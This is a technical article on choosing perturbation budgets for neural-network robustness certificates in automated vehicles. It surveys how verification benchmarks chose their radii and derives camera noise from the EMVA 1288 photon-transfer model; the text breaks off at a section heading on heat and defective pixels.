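# Deriving perturbation budgets for robustness certificates from measured sensor noise

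## What a robustness certificate proves and why its radius matters

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about a neural network, a program that computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic whose constants are learned from examples. It proves that the output stays the same, or changes by no more than a tolerance, for every input in a stated set around one particular input. Researchers have worked on such proofs since the mid-2010s, mostly for networks that classify images. Automated vehicles are an obvious application because cameras and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) do not return exactly the same data twice, even from a scene in which nothing moves, and the network that processes the data should still give the same answer.

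Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after one pixel changes colour. They concede that the example is artificial, but testing is a poor way to rule out others like it. A test covers only the input on which it runs (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026), and even a strip of four pixels with 256 grey levels each has more than four billion possible contents.

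### Local robustness

The property that a certificate proves is local robustness. Write f for the network, x for the nominal input (the recorded input around which somebody computes the certificate) and S(x) for the set of inputs around it. A classifier's decision is the class with the highest output score, and the network is locally robust at x if

for all x′ in S(x): class f(x′) = class f(x).

This definition compares the network's output across the set with its output at x. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also give a version that compares the output with the true label. The two definitions differ when the network is wrong at x, because a certificate under the first then proves that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the set.

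Many driving networks output a number, such as the distance to the car in front, and no one can expect a number to stay exactly constant. The regression version therefore allows a tolerance Δ for each output j:

for all x′ in S(x): |f_j(x′) − f_j(x)| ≤ Δ_j.

*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) uses a tolerance of this sort, measured from the label, for a network that locates the centre of the vehicle's own lane. Cheng takes Δ from the quality contract between carmaker and supplier, or from the uncertainty of labelling. In a preliminary trial, two attempts to mark the lane centre on the same 1280-pixel-wide image commonly differed by 10 pixels. Both sources of Δ are outside the network. An outside source is harder to find for the perturbation bound on the input side, because that bound applies to values at an inner layer, and no sensor datasheet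 gives a number for those.

### Norm balls and parameter ranges

A strip of four pixels with grey levels 40, 40, 200 and 200 forms a dark-to-bright edge. The most common choice for S is the ℓ∞ ball, which contains every image whose values each differ from the original by at most ε. With ε = 2, each pixel can change by up to two grey levels independently of its neighbours, which gives 5⁴ = 625 images with whole-number values. The ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean distance from the original, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, to at most ε. With ε = 2, it contains only 89 of the 625 images. One pixel can change by 2, or all four by 1, but changing all four by 2 gives a distance of 4, which is outside the ball.

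That gap grows with the number of pixel values, n, because the farthest corner of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lies at Euclidean distance ε√n. A radius therefore means little without its norm. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 grey levels or a thousand pixels by 8 each. Spread evenly over a million values, the same radius allows a change of a quarter of a grey level in each.

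The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls also suit different disturbances. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, compares a handwritten 7 with a copy that has one small bright dot. On the 0-to-1 scale, the two images are distance 1 apart in both norms. But the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images, neither of which is a 7, while the ℓ2 ball lets only a few pixels change that much.

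A parameter range describes the set by its physical cause. Suppose the camera turns very slightly, so that the strip moves sideways by t pixels, with t anywhere between 0 and 0.1. Each new value is then a mixture of the old value and its right-hand neighbour, in the proportions 1 − t and t. If the scene beyond the strip is also at 200, only the second pixel changes, and the set is

S = {(40, 40 + 160t, 200, 200) : 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1}.

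This is a line segment whose far end is 16 grey levels from the original. An ℓ∞ ball needs ε = 16 to contain it, and that ball also contains (56, 24, 184, 216), which no sideways movement of this scene could produce.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) define such sets for real images. Their example is a traffic sign seen by a camera whose yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis, varies from 0° to 10°. For each angle κ, they find the point in the original image that maps to each pixel and interpolate between the neighbouring values. One pixel goes from black to white to grey as the angle increases. They then bound each pixel's value above and below by piecewise-linear functions of κ, which a verifier can process. They argue that a norm ball large enough to contain these images gives bounds too loose to prove anything.

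*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) raises a related objection for lighting, weather and motion blur, which change pixels together rather than independently. It instead uses a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the original image and a number of perturbed copies. This captures brightness and contrast shifts exactly, and small colour shifts approximately. The MetaRoom benchmark for indoor robots, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), uses a cruder compromise. Its designers projected a scene from many camera positions within a small range and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel, which gives a box with a separate width for every pixel. For the four-pixel strip, this box would equal the line segment, since only one pixel changes, but in an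 image with many edges it would again include combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

### How a verifier reaches a proof

A verifier is a program that takes the network and the set and tries to bound every output that the set can produce. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and it uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

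z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

We want to prove that y₁ is never smaller than y₂. Both sums in the top line lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2. Therefore z₃ lies between 0 and 8, and z₄ lies between 0 and 4. Then y₁ is at least 0 and y₂ is at most 0, which proves the property for the whole square of inputs.

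Simple intervals overestimate the maximum of z₃, which is really 6, because they ignore the fact that z₁ and z₂ cannot both reach 2 at once. Kwiatkowska and Zhang propagate linear functions of the inputs instead and get a bound of 7. A successful proof is still valid despite the overestimate, because the computed range always contains the real one. A verifier with this property is called sound. But the overestimates build up over many layers, and the computed ranges of two classes may overlap even though the real outputs never do. The verifier then proves neither that the classification is robust nor that it isn't.

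An incomplete verifier can leave a case undecided. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates it. It may encode each ReLU exactly, as a choice between two linear cases, and pass the resulting constraints to a solver. Or it may use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one until all are settled. The number of cases can grow exponentially. *E-Globe* (2026) attributes the poor scaling of complete methods to the NP-completeness of exact verification. In practice, a complete verifier has a time limit and may return "unknown".

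*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. The benchmarks range from networks with a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million, and some of that classifier's instances perturb all 150,528 input values.

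Their report also describes a limit of these proofs. Many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, but a deployed network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic, and the two may give different results for inputs very close to a decision boundary. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on a CPU, account for the rounding. In 2026 the organisers also stopped crediting counterexamples that lay slightly outside the stated input set, because widening the set even slightly can make a true property false.

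### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid bounding the network's layers altogether. They build a new classifier g from the original network f. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and returns the class that f is most likely to give for the noisy image. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the most likely class, and pB an upper bound on the probability of every other class. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x, in Euclidean distance, than

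R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, for example, R is about 0.32, enough to change one pixel by 82 grey levels or a thousand pixels by between two and three.

The argument is simplest with two classes. Shifting the input by δ shifts every noisy image by δ. Among all classifiers that give the winning class probability pA at x, the one most affected by the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the winning class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). The probability falls no lower for any other classifier. The proof assumes nothing about the internal structure of f, so it applies to networks of any size.

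The guarantee applies only to g, so a vehicle that runs f alone is not covered. To run g, the vehicle must classify many noisy copies of each frame. With 100 copies per image, a prediction on the ImageNet photo collection took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds. The designer chooses σ and adds the noise on purpose, so σ is not a measurement of the sensor's own noise.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples, normally 100,000 per image. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust, so the guarantee is probabilistic, whereas the interval proof above is deterministic. The 0.1% refers to bad luck in the sampling, not to a failure rate on the road. If the sampling went well, the result holds for every perturbation shorter than R, including the worst one. Ladner and colleagues list another probabilistic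 method, in the tool NNV, which is based on conformal prediction and handles large networks and inputs better than the tool's exact methods.

### Certified radius and perturbation budget

Every method yields a certified radius, which is the size of the set for which a verifier has proved robustness. The perturbation budget is the set of input changes that engineers expect during operation, so a certificate should cover it. The certified radius depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit, while the budget depends on the sensor, its mounting and the weather. A better verifier may increase the certified radius, but it does not change the budget.

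In the four-pixel example, a verifier might prove robustness for the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 2. If the camera can also turn enough to move the image by a tenth of a pixel, the budget contains a change of 16 grey levels, which the certificate does not cover, though it is still true. If the verifier failed to prove robustness for ε = 16, the engineer would not know whether the network is fragile under camera movement or only under patterns that no camera movement produces.

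The set S can also be too large. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let the user specify the region around an image, on the assumption that a human would give every image in it the same class. S should therefore be large enough to cover the budget but small enough for that assumption to hold, since a network that gives the same label to images of different classes is wrong about some of them. Large radii also reduce accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier that did best at radius 0.5 classified 67% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 44% for the one that did best at radius 3.0. An engineer who chooses a larger radius than necessary as a precaution may end up with a worse network.

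Verification research offers little help with choosing S. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification, and benchmark radii, such as the values from 1 to 15 in the competition's traffic-sign task, do not come from sensor measurements. A proof over S applies on the road only if real sensor inputs fall in S, so the central question is how to justify S for a particular vehicle.

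In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state this dependence in general terms: a guarantee about a model implies one about the real system when an assumption connects the two. Without that assumption, the guarantee covers only the model. They found 423 assumptions in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring, and those about sensing and perception were often underspecified.

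The assumption connecting a robustness certificate to real operation has two parts. First, the scene must resemble one for which somebody has computed a certificate, because a proof about one recorded image covers only perturbations of that image, not images of other scenes. Second, the perturbation must lie within the budget S. Noise models often have tails with no sharp cutoff, so the second part usually holds for only a share of real operating inputs, and this share is called coverage.

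A safety argument is a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A certificate can be part of the evidence for a claim about how the network behaves. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a developer intends an automated vehicle to operate, such as road types, speeds, light and weather. The ODD determines what the budget has to include. For example, the budget must cover fog up to a certain density if the vehicle may drive in such fog, but it can omit snow if the vehicle must stop when snow falls.

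To derive a justified perturbation set, an engineer first measures the sensor, for instance how much each pixel fluctuates under constant light or how far a camera sits from its intended angle. A noise model extends these measurements to light levels, temperatures and individual sensors that nobody measured. The engineer then carries the model through the image signal processor (ISP), which turns raw sensor values into the image the network receives, because the certificate applies to that image. The result determines the set, which may be a ball, a box or a parameter range, and the verifier tries to prove that the network is robust over it. The safety claim then depends on the proof and on every assumption made in these steps. If the noise model is wrong, the proof remains valid but the claim may be false. The verifier cannot detect the error because it receives only the network and the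 set.

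## How published work chooses the radius

A verifier accepts any input set, so whoever states the problem chooses the radius. The best current record of these choices comes from the 2026 verification competition, because Ladner and colleagues reproduce what researchers wrote about the benchmarks they proposed. A benchmark is a group of instances, each with a network, an input set, a required output property and a time limit. Many of the radii were chosen because the time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours and the instances should show which tools are better.

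### Radii in the 2026 competition

The vision-transformer benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, or one grey level. Before picking images, its designers ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes an image in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever the change exceeds the radius. They dropped every image that the attack made the network misclassify, using up to 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. They also dropped the images that a simple bound-propagation method could easily verify, and drew 100 images per network at random from the rest.

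This is a sensible way to compare tools, but it means a tool's score is not a robustness rate. Suppose the attack breaks 300 of 1,000 images and the simple method verifies 500. A better tool that verifies half of the remaining 200 scores 50%, although the network is provably robust on 600 of the 1,000. If the attack had broken 700 images and the simple method had verified 100, the tool would still score 50% for verifying half of the remaining 200, but the network would be provably robust on only 200 of the 1,000.

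For his benchmark of networks trained to be easy to certify, Konstantin Kaulen selected images by difficulty even more directly. He ran the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on a second photo collection. He sorted the images by how long the tool needed and drew ten per network. Six of each ten had taken more than 100 seconds or exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds.

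The traffic-sign benchmark is closer to driving. Its designers took three random photographs of German road signs for each of three networks and tried ε = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on each photograph, for a total of 45 instances. They mention shade, faded colours and changes of perspective as difficulties in the photographs, but do not connect these to the five radii. A series of radii is more useful than a single value, because an engineer who later measures a camera's noise can look up the nearest one. Three images per network are too few to support broad conclusions about road signs.

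In the power-flow benchmark, a neural network predicts how to run an electricity grid, and the perturbation changes the demand for power. The designers concede that this perturbation "does not exactly match physical laws". They adjusted its size, and the tolerance on the output, by testing whether PGD could easily find a violation. The input set therefore depends partly on the network under test, and a more fragile network would get a smaller set or a looser tolerance. A perturbation budget, however, should stay the same whichever network the vehicle uses.

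Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark in which a network estimates a mechanical component's remaining useful life from sensor readings. A script perturbs 2 to 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40%. A sensor-based range would have been natural here, but the description gives no sensor accuracy from which those percentages could follow. Because they span a factor of eight, they seem more likely to have been chosen to vary the difficulty than to represent a measurement tolerance.

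A radius stated in physical units may also have no measurement behind it. The MetaRoom benchmark, like the homography work of Durand and colleagues, specifies camera movements, and its examples are a shift of 0.01 mm and a rotation of 0.00025°. MetaRoom describes these radii as tiny and gives no mounting tolerance or vibration measurement to support them.

The benchmark closest to deriving its input set from data uses text. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted every version into a list of 30 numbers, and used the smallest box containing all of them as the input set. The equivalent for a camera would be a box around repeated frames of a motionless scene. None of the 23 benchmarks the report describes does this or justifies its input range with a sensor measurement. Another seven, including one on adaptive cruise control, had no description yet.

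### Where 8/255 came from

Most of the conventional image radii come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which adds to an image x the perturbation

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

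where J is the error that training minimises, θ stands for the network's parameters and y is the correct label. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same ε, so the altered image sits at a corner of an ℓ∞ ball. Goodfellow and colleagues described the change as imperceptibly small. The manual for an early attack library, *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), presents ε as a trade-off: a larger value fools the network more often but is easier for a person to notice. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) instead explains the equal limit on every pixel as a way to control the cost of attacking.

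Requiring that a perturbation be invisible sets at most an upper limit on the radius, since a viewer who cannot see a change of two grey levels cannot see a change of one. The file format sets a lower limit of one grey level, which *Robust Convolutional Neural Networks under Adversarial Noise* (2015) identifies as the smallest effective change because an 8-bit image stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. The paper also describes adversarial perturbations as "hardly observed in the natural environment", so researchers were already distinguishing them from ordinary noise.

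Between those limits, early experiments gave little reason to prefer one value. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), cites work by Kurakin and colleagues in which the fast gradient sign method's error rates on ImageNet stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32. The amount of computation also mattered. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an iterative attack that moved each pixel by one grey level per step, with the number of steps chosen heuristically so that the image could reach the edge of the ball with a manageable amount of computation.

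In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. They wanted the perturbation set to capture "perceptual similarity between images" and chose the ℓ∞ ball, which others had recently studied, but they gave no reason for the number 8. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they used 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 76 grey levels. A change that large is easy to see, so imperceptibility cannot explain both values. The difference may reflect what networks could withstand at the time, since their best MNIST network kept 89% accuracy under the strongest attack at 0.3, while the CIFAR-10 network kept only 46% at 8. They derived only one limit: an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

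Later researchers used 8/255 because earlier results had used it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) compares its networks with "standard benchmarks in the literature" at 8/255 and at larger radii. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) tests ready-made networks that rank well on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. It uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, neither of which describes a camera's noise.

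The 2020 results also show that a network's accuracy at one radius is a poor guide to its accuracy at another. A network trained against perturbations of 8/255 classified 87% of unperturbed images correctly. Its accuracy under attack was 53% at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255. If a sensor's real perturbations were twice the conventional radius of 8/255, a good result at that radius would be weak evidence of robustness to them.

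Work on certification has often used a smaller radius. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) includes tests on a CIFAR-10 network with provable robustness at 2/255, a quarter of the usual attack radius. A likely reason is that proofs become much harder to obtain as the ball grows. Kaulen trained the same network design for both radii in 2026, and α,β-CROWN certified 66% of test images at 2/255 but 35% at 8/255.

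### Studies of vehicles and engines

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a small robot car that uses a camera to follow a track of Lego road plates. Its network takes a 112 by 112 pixel greyscale image and returns the coordinates of the centre of the path. Bukhari and colleagues name the camera model, but they set ε to 0.001 and 0.01 on the normalised image without giving a reason or citing any noise figure for that camera. If the normalised scale runs from 0 to 1, those values are about a quarter of a grey level and two and a half grey levels.

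Even the smaller value was too large for a useful guarantee. With ε = 0.001, the verification tool NNV put the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107, and with ε = 0.01 between 1 and 112, which is the full width of the image. Training the network with the robustness property as an extra objective did not narrow the ranges, which were slightly wider at 0.001 and the same at 0.01. Bukhari and colleagues attribute the wide ranges to the network's sensitivity, but a tool that overestimates could also produce them. Without a measured noise level, it is also unclear how much the wide ranges matter. They would be a serious problem if the camera's noise reached a quarter of a grey level, but less serious if the noise stayed far below that.

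In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a neural network that parks a simulated car using 61 lidar beams. They added Gaussian noise to the lidar signal, which runs from −1 to 1, and raised it step by step to a standard deviation above 1, more than half the signal's range. At each noise level they drew 1,000 noisy inputs and checked whether the network produced a dangerous command, such as strong acceleration combined with a sharp turn. The results show how the network's behaviour changes with noise, but only for the sampled inputs, and they leave verification over input ranges to future work. They also chose the distances and angles of the parking scenes arbitrarily, aiming to make the scenes difficult.

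Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider changes in brightness, rotations, shifts and motion blur, all of which a driving camera encounters. They train a second network to represent the altered images with a few variables, then verify the controller over regions of those variables. But their images come from a driving simulator, so there was no physical camera to measure.

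The clearest case of a bound tied to a device comes from *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), a collaboration with the car supplier Bosch. The paper describes a virtual sensor, a network that estimates a quantity from the readings of other sensors. This one uses a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another to estimate how much fuel the engine has injected. It has only 32 hidden units because it must fit on an engine controller.

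"Based on the noise levels observed in the sensor measurements", they allowed each reading in the series to change by 1% and the single reading by 0.1%. All inputs run from 0 to 1, so for a series x₁, …, x_{K−1} and a single reading x_K the set is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 0.01 for i < K, and |x′_K − x_K| ≤ 0.001,

with any value outside 0 to 1 cut back to that range. This is a box with a different width for each sensor. A single ε would have to be 0.01 to cover it, which would allow the second sensor ten times its observed noise.

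On 1,000 test examples, a conventionally trained network had a mean relative error of 6.6% without noise. Random noise from the box raised this to 8.8%, and the worst perturbations that PGD found raised it to 43.9%. Wong and colleagues then trained a network to minimise a provable bound on its error. Its error without noise was higher, at 10.8%, but an exact solver proved that its mean error could not exceed 16.5% for any perturbations in the box. Checking all the test examples took 15 to 20 minutes.

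The gap between 8.8% and 43.9% matters for any budget based on measurements. Real noise isn't designed to mislead the network, and Wong and colleagues accept that the worst case may never occur in an engine. They use the worst case because a bound over the whole box holds for every noise pattern inside it, including patterns that nobody has recorded.

The study's derivation is also short, and it does not specify whether 1% is the largest deviation observed, one standard deviation or a rounded figure. If the noise were Gaussian and 1% were one standard deviation, about a third of individual readings would fall outside the box. If 1% were three standard deviations, about 0.3% would. The study therefore ties the bound to a device but does not establish what share of readings the bound covers.

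### What each reason depends on

The reasons so far fall into five types, and the useful difference between them is what would make the number change.

| Reason for the number | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Human perception | "Imperceptibly small" changes in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | Another viewer or display |
| Comparability | 8/255 in *How many perturbations break this model?* | A new convention among researchers |
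| Solver difficulty | Power-flow perturbations in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report | A stronger attack, a better verifier or another network |
| Attacker model | The cost of attacking in *Feature Squeezing* | An attacker with other means |
| Physical measurement | The 1% and 0.1% of Wong and colleagues | Another sensor |

If a carmaker replaced a camera with a noisier one, only a radius derived from measured sensor noise would have to change. The reason for using a particular radius can also change. Researchers first justified 8/255 by perceptual similarity, and many now use it because others do.

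### The case for a conventional radius

A conventional radius is useful because it lets readers compare results across papers. The certified network in the 2019 Wasserstein study classified 66% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Kaulen's best-certified network from 2026 reaches 84% at the same radius of 2/255. If Kaulen had reported only the version for 8/255, which reaches 57%, the newer work would have looked worse.

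Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend norm balls on other grounds. They argue that robustness in an ℓp norm ball (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞) is a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, whatever else an attacker might do. They offer this in response to the objections that a norm ball is too weak, because real attackers do not restrict themselves to small changes, and that it is too strong, because only an attacker with complete control of the input could choose any point in it. They add that the methods also work for other sets, for instance by bounding the angle of a rotation instead of the pixels. They also doubt that anyone can formally define the set of all images that look alike to a person. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

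They define verified robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a certifier proves robustness at radius ε. They prove that the network's accuracy on perturbed inputs is at least this share, however an attacker chooses perturbations within the ball of radius ε around each input. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within each ball. An attacker can be any rule for choosing a perturbation, including a random one, so the result also covers sensor noise that stays inside the ball. It gives no bound for noise that leaves the ball, and choosing ε by convention gives no evidence of how often that happens.

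The attacker model does not justify 8/255 for a vehicle either. Mangal and colleagues mention patches that make a network misclassify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and a patch can change the pixels it covers by far more than eight grey levels. An attacker who can alter every pixel separately probably has access to the digital image. Such an attacker would limit the change to eight grey levels only to avoid being noticed, but nobody checks each frame before an automated vehicle acts on it.

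The idea of a minimal requirement is more convincing at small radii. A network that changes its answer when each pixel moves by one grey level is hard to trust with any camera. But a larger radius can greatly reduce ordinary accuracy, which falls by 26 percentage points between 2/255 and 8/255 for Kaulen's networks of the same design. Whether a vehicle should accept that loss depends on how much its camera's output varies.

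## Camera noise from the photon count to the network's input

Part of the variation in a camera's output comes from light itself, because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects an average of 5,000 electrons per frame will typically be off that average by about 70 in any one frame, however good the sensor is. The electronics then add more noise. The European Machine Vision Association's EMVA 1288 standard describes how to measure this noise, and a perturbation budget can start from the same measurements.

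### From photons to grey values

In Release 4.0 Linear, the version for cameras whose grey value rises in proportion to the light, EMVA (2021) describes a pixel as a short chain of steps. During the exposure, an average of μp photons hit the pixel. A fraction η of them, the quantum efficiency, release electrons, so the average number of electrons is μe = ημp. The electronics convert this charge to a voltage, amplify it and turn it into a whole number. The system gain K is the number of grey levels per electron. Since some electrons, μd on average, are present even in the dark, the mean grey value is

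μy = K(μe + μd).

Noise enters at three points. The electron count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so light contributes a variance of μe. This is photon noise, or shot noise. The readout and amplifier circuits contribute dark noise, which the model treats as normally distributed with variance σd². Rounding to whole grey levels adds quantisation noise, with variance σq² = 1/12. The variances add up, and the gain multiplies the first two by K²:

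σy² = K²(σd² + μe) + σq².

Nobody can observe μe directly, but it equals (μy − μdark)/K, where μdark = Kμd is the mean grey value without light. Substituting this gives the central equation of the standard:

σy² = K²σd² + σq² + K(μy − μdark).

The first two terms are the same for every pixel value, and the third grows with brightness. Computer-vision researchers call nearly the same equation the Poisson-Gaussian model and write it as variance = a × signal + b, where a corresponds to K and b to the two constant terms.

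### An 8-bit example

Suppose an 8-bit camera reaches full scale, 255, at 10,000 electrons and has a dark noise of 5 electrons. Then K = 0.0255. For a dark pixel 5 grey levels above the dark value,

σy² = 0.0255² × 5² + 1/12 + 0.0255 × 5 = 0.016 + 0.083 + 0.128 = 0.227,

so the standard deviation is about 0.5 grey levels. In brighter pixels the photon term is much larger than the other two. At night the camera amplifies the signal more. With sixteen times the gain, or about 24 decibels (dB), it reaches full scale at only 625 electrons, and the same grey value then represents far fewer photons.

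| Raw grey value above dark | Noise at base gain | Noise at sixteen times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 128 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| 252 | 2.6 | 10.3 |

The largest value in the table is more than twenty times the smallest, so a single ε fits the noise poorly. The conventional ε of 8 grey levels is more than four standard deviations of the noise at mid-scale by day, but only about one at night. An ε large enough for bright pixels at night would let a dark daytime pixel change by many times its real noise.

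A box with a separate width for each pixel fits the noise better than a box with one width for all pixels, and verifiers already accept such boxes, as in the MetaRoom benchmark. The engineer would compute the noise standard deviation σy from the pixel's grey value and the gain recorded with the frame, then set the width to a fixed multiple of σy. The right multiple depends on the tails of the noise distribution.

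### Measuring gain and dark noise

The photon transfer method finds K and σd from images alone. The engineer removes the lens, lights the sensor evenly and takes two frames at the same exposure. Subtracting one from the other cancels every fixed difference between pixels and leaves only temporal noise. Both frames contribute noise, so the difference has twice the temporal variance of a single frame, and the engineer halves it. When the variance is averaged over a megapixel sensor, one pair of frames gives it to within about 0.14%.

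The same doubling of variance affects a certificate, because the nominal input is itself a noisy frame. The difference between it and another frame of the same scene has a standard deviation of √2σy, or 2.6 grey levels instead of 1.8 at mid-scale by day.

The engineer repeats the measurement at 50 or more exposure levels and plots the variance against the mean grey value above dark. According to the central equation, the points lie on a straight line with slope K and height K²σd² + σq² at zero signal. Under the standard, the engineer fits the line only up to 70% of saturation, because clipping at the maximum value reduces the variance of very bright pixels, and measures the dark noise directly from a pair of frames taken without light at the shortest exposure.

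For the example camera, the slope would be 0.0255 and the offset about 0.10. Subtracting 1/12 from the offset, taking the square root and dividing by K would not reliably recover the 5 electrons of dark noise, because rounding dominates the dark variance when that variance is below 0.24. Under the standard, one can then state only an upper limit on σd of 0.40/K, or about 16 electrons here. A 12-bit output from the same sensor would have a dark noise of about two grey levels, which is easy to measure. The calibration should therefore use the highest bit depth available, even if the network receives 8-bit images.

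*An extensible software platform for automated operational and characterization testing* gives a worked case from September 2026, so readers can compare a real camera with the example.

In that 2026 paper, the platform took ten frames at each of 26 exposure levels with a VPX1081 camera. The points fitted a straight line almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999), and the slope gave 1.372 electrons per grey level, which is 1/K. The median temporal noise without light, measured from a hundred further frames, was 3.74 grey levels, or 5.13 electrons, close to the dark noise in the example.

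### How well the model fits

The fit can also be good outside an optics laboratory. In *Rawgment*, Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) calibrated a Sony sensor using only a colour chart. At each gain (6, 12 and 24 dB), they took two bursts of 100 raw frames under different light. For 27,648 pixel samples per gain, they computed the mean and variance over the 100 frames and fitted a line, with R² between 0.983 and 0.988.

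Yoshimura and colleagues also tested whether each pixel's 100 values could come from a normal distribution. Most pixels passed, except for dark ones, which take only a few distinct values. They attribute the failures to that rather than to skew. A hundred values can support the general shape of a distribution, but they contain almost no information about rare large deviations.

Their model splits the dark noise into a part that arises before the amplifier and scales with the gain, and a part that arises after it and does not. An engineer who knows both parts can predict the noise at unmeasured gains. *TaCOS* (2024) describes a similar extrapolation across exposure times and gains for a FLIR Flea3 camera, and its predicted noise curves closely matched captured data.

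Camera noise is harder to model in extreme low light. In *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2021) trained denoising networks on artificial noise and tested them on real photographs from a Sony camera, so more realistic training noise should give cleaner results. They compared the Poisson-Gaussian model with noise taken from real dark frames. At ordinary exposure, networks trained on the two scored almost the same, at 53.8 and 53.9 dB (higher is better). At the darkest setting, they scored 43.8 dB with the Poisson-Gaussian model and 45.5 dB with the real noise.

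Part of the difference comes from noise that neighbouring pixels share. When Zhang and colleagues drew each pixel's noise separately from the dark frames, the result at the darkest setting was only 42.6 dB, worse than the simple model, even though every value came from the real sensor. Rounding in the dark frames also contributed. *HDR-Polar1K* (2026) simulates shared noise for a Sony IMX250MYR sensor, with noise that depends on gain, exposure time and temperature. In the simulator, each pair of rows shares one random value per frame, and so does each column. An ℓ∞ ball or box contains the resulting stripes if it is wide enough, but EMVA's linear model assumes that every pixel's noise is independent.

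High dynamic range (HDR) sensors, common in vehicles, pose another difficulty because they merge signals recorded at different sensitivities. *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025) reports that the mean response of one HDR camera deviated from a straight line by only 0.102%, even though the camera switches between two gain channels at about 1,800 grey levels. The noise curve may still not be straight, because the two channels can have different dark noise. The linearity test also excludes signals below 5% of saturation, the lowest 13 grey levels on an 8-bit scale.

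### Heat, fixed patterns and defective pixels

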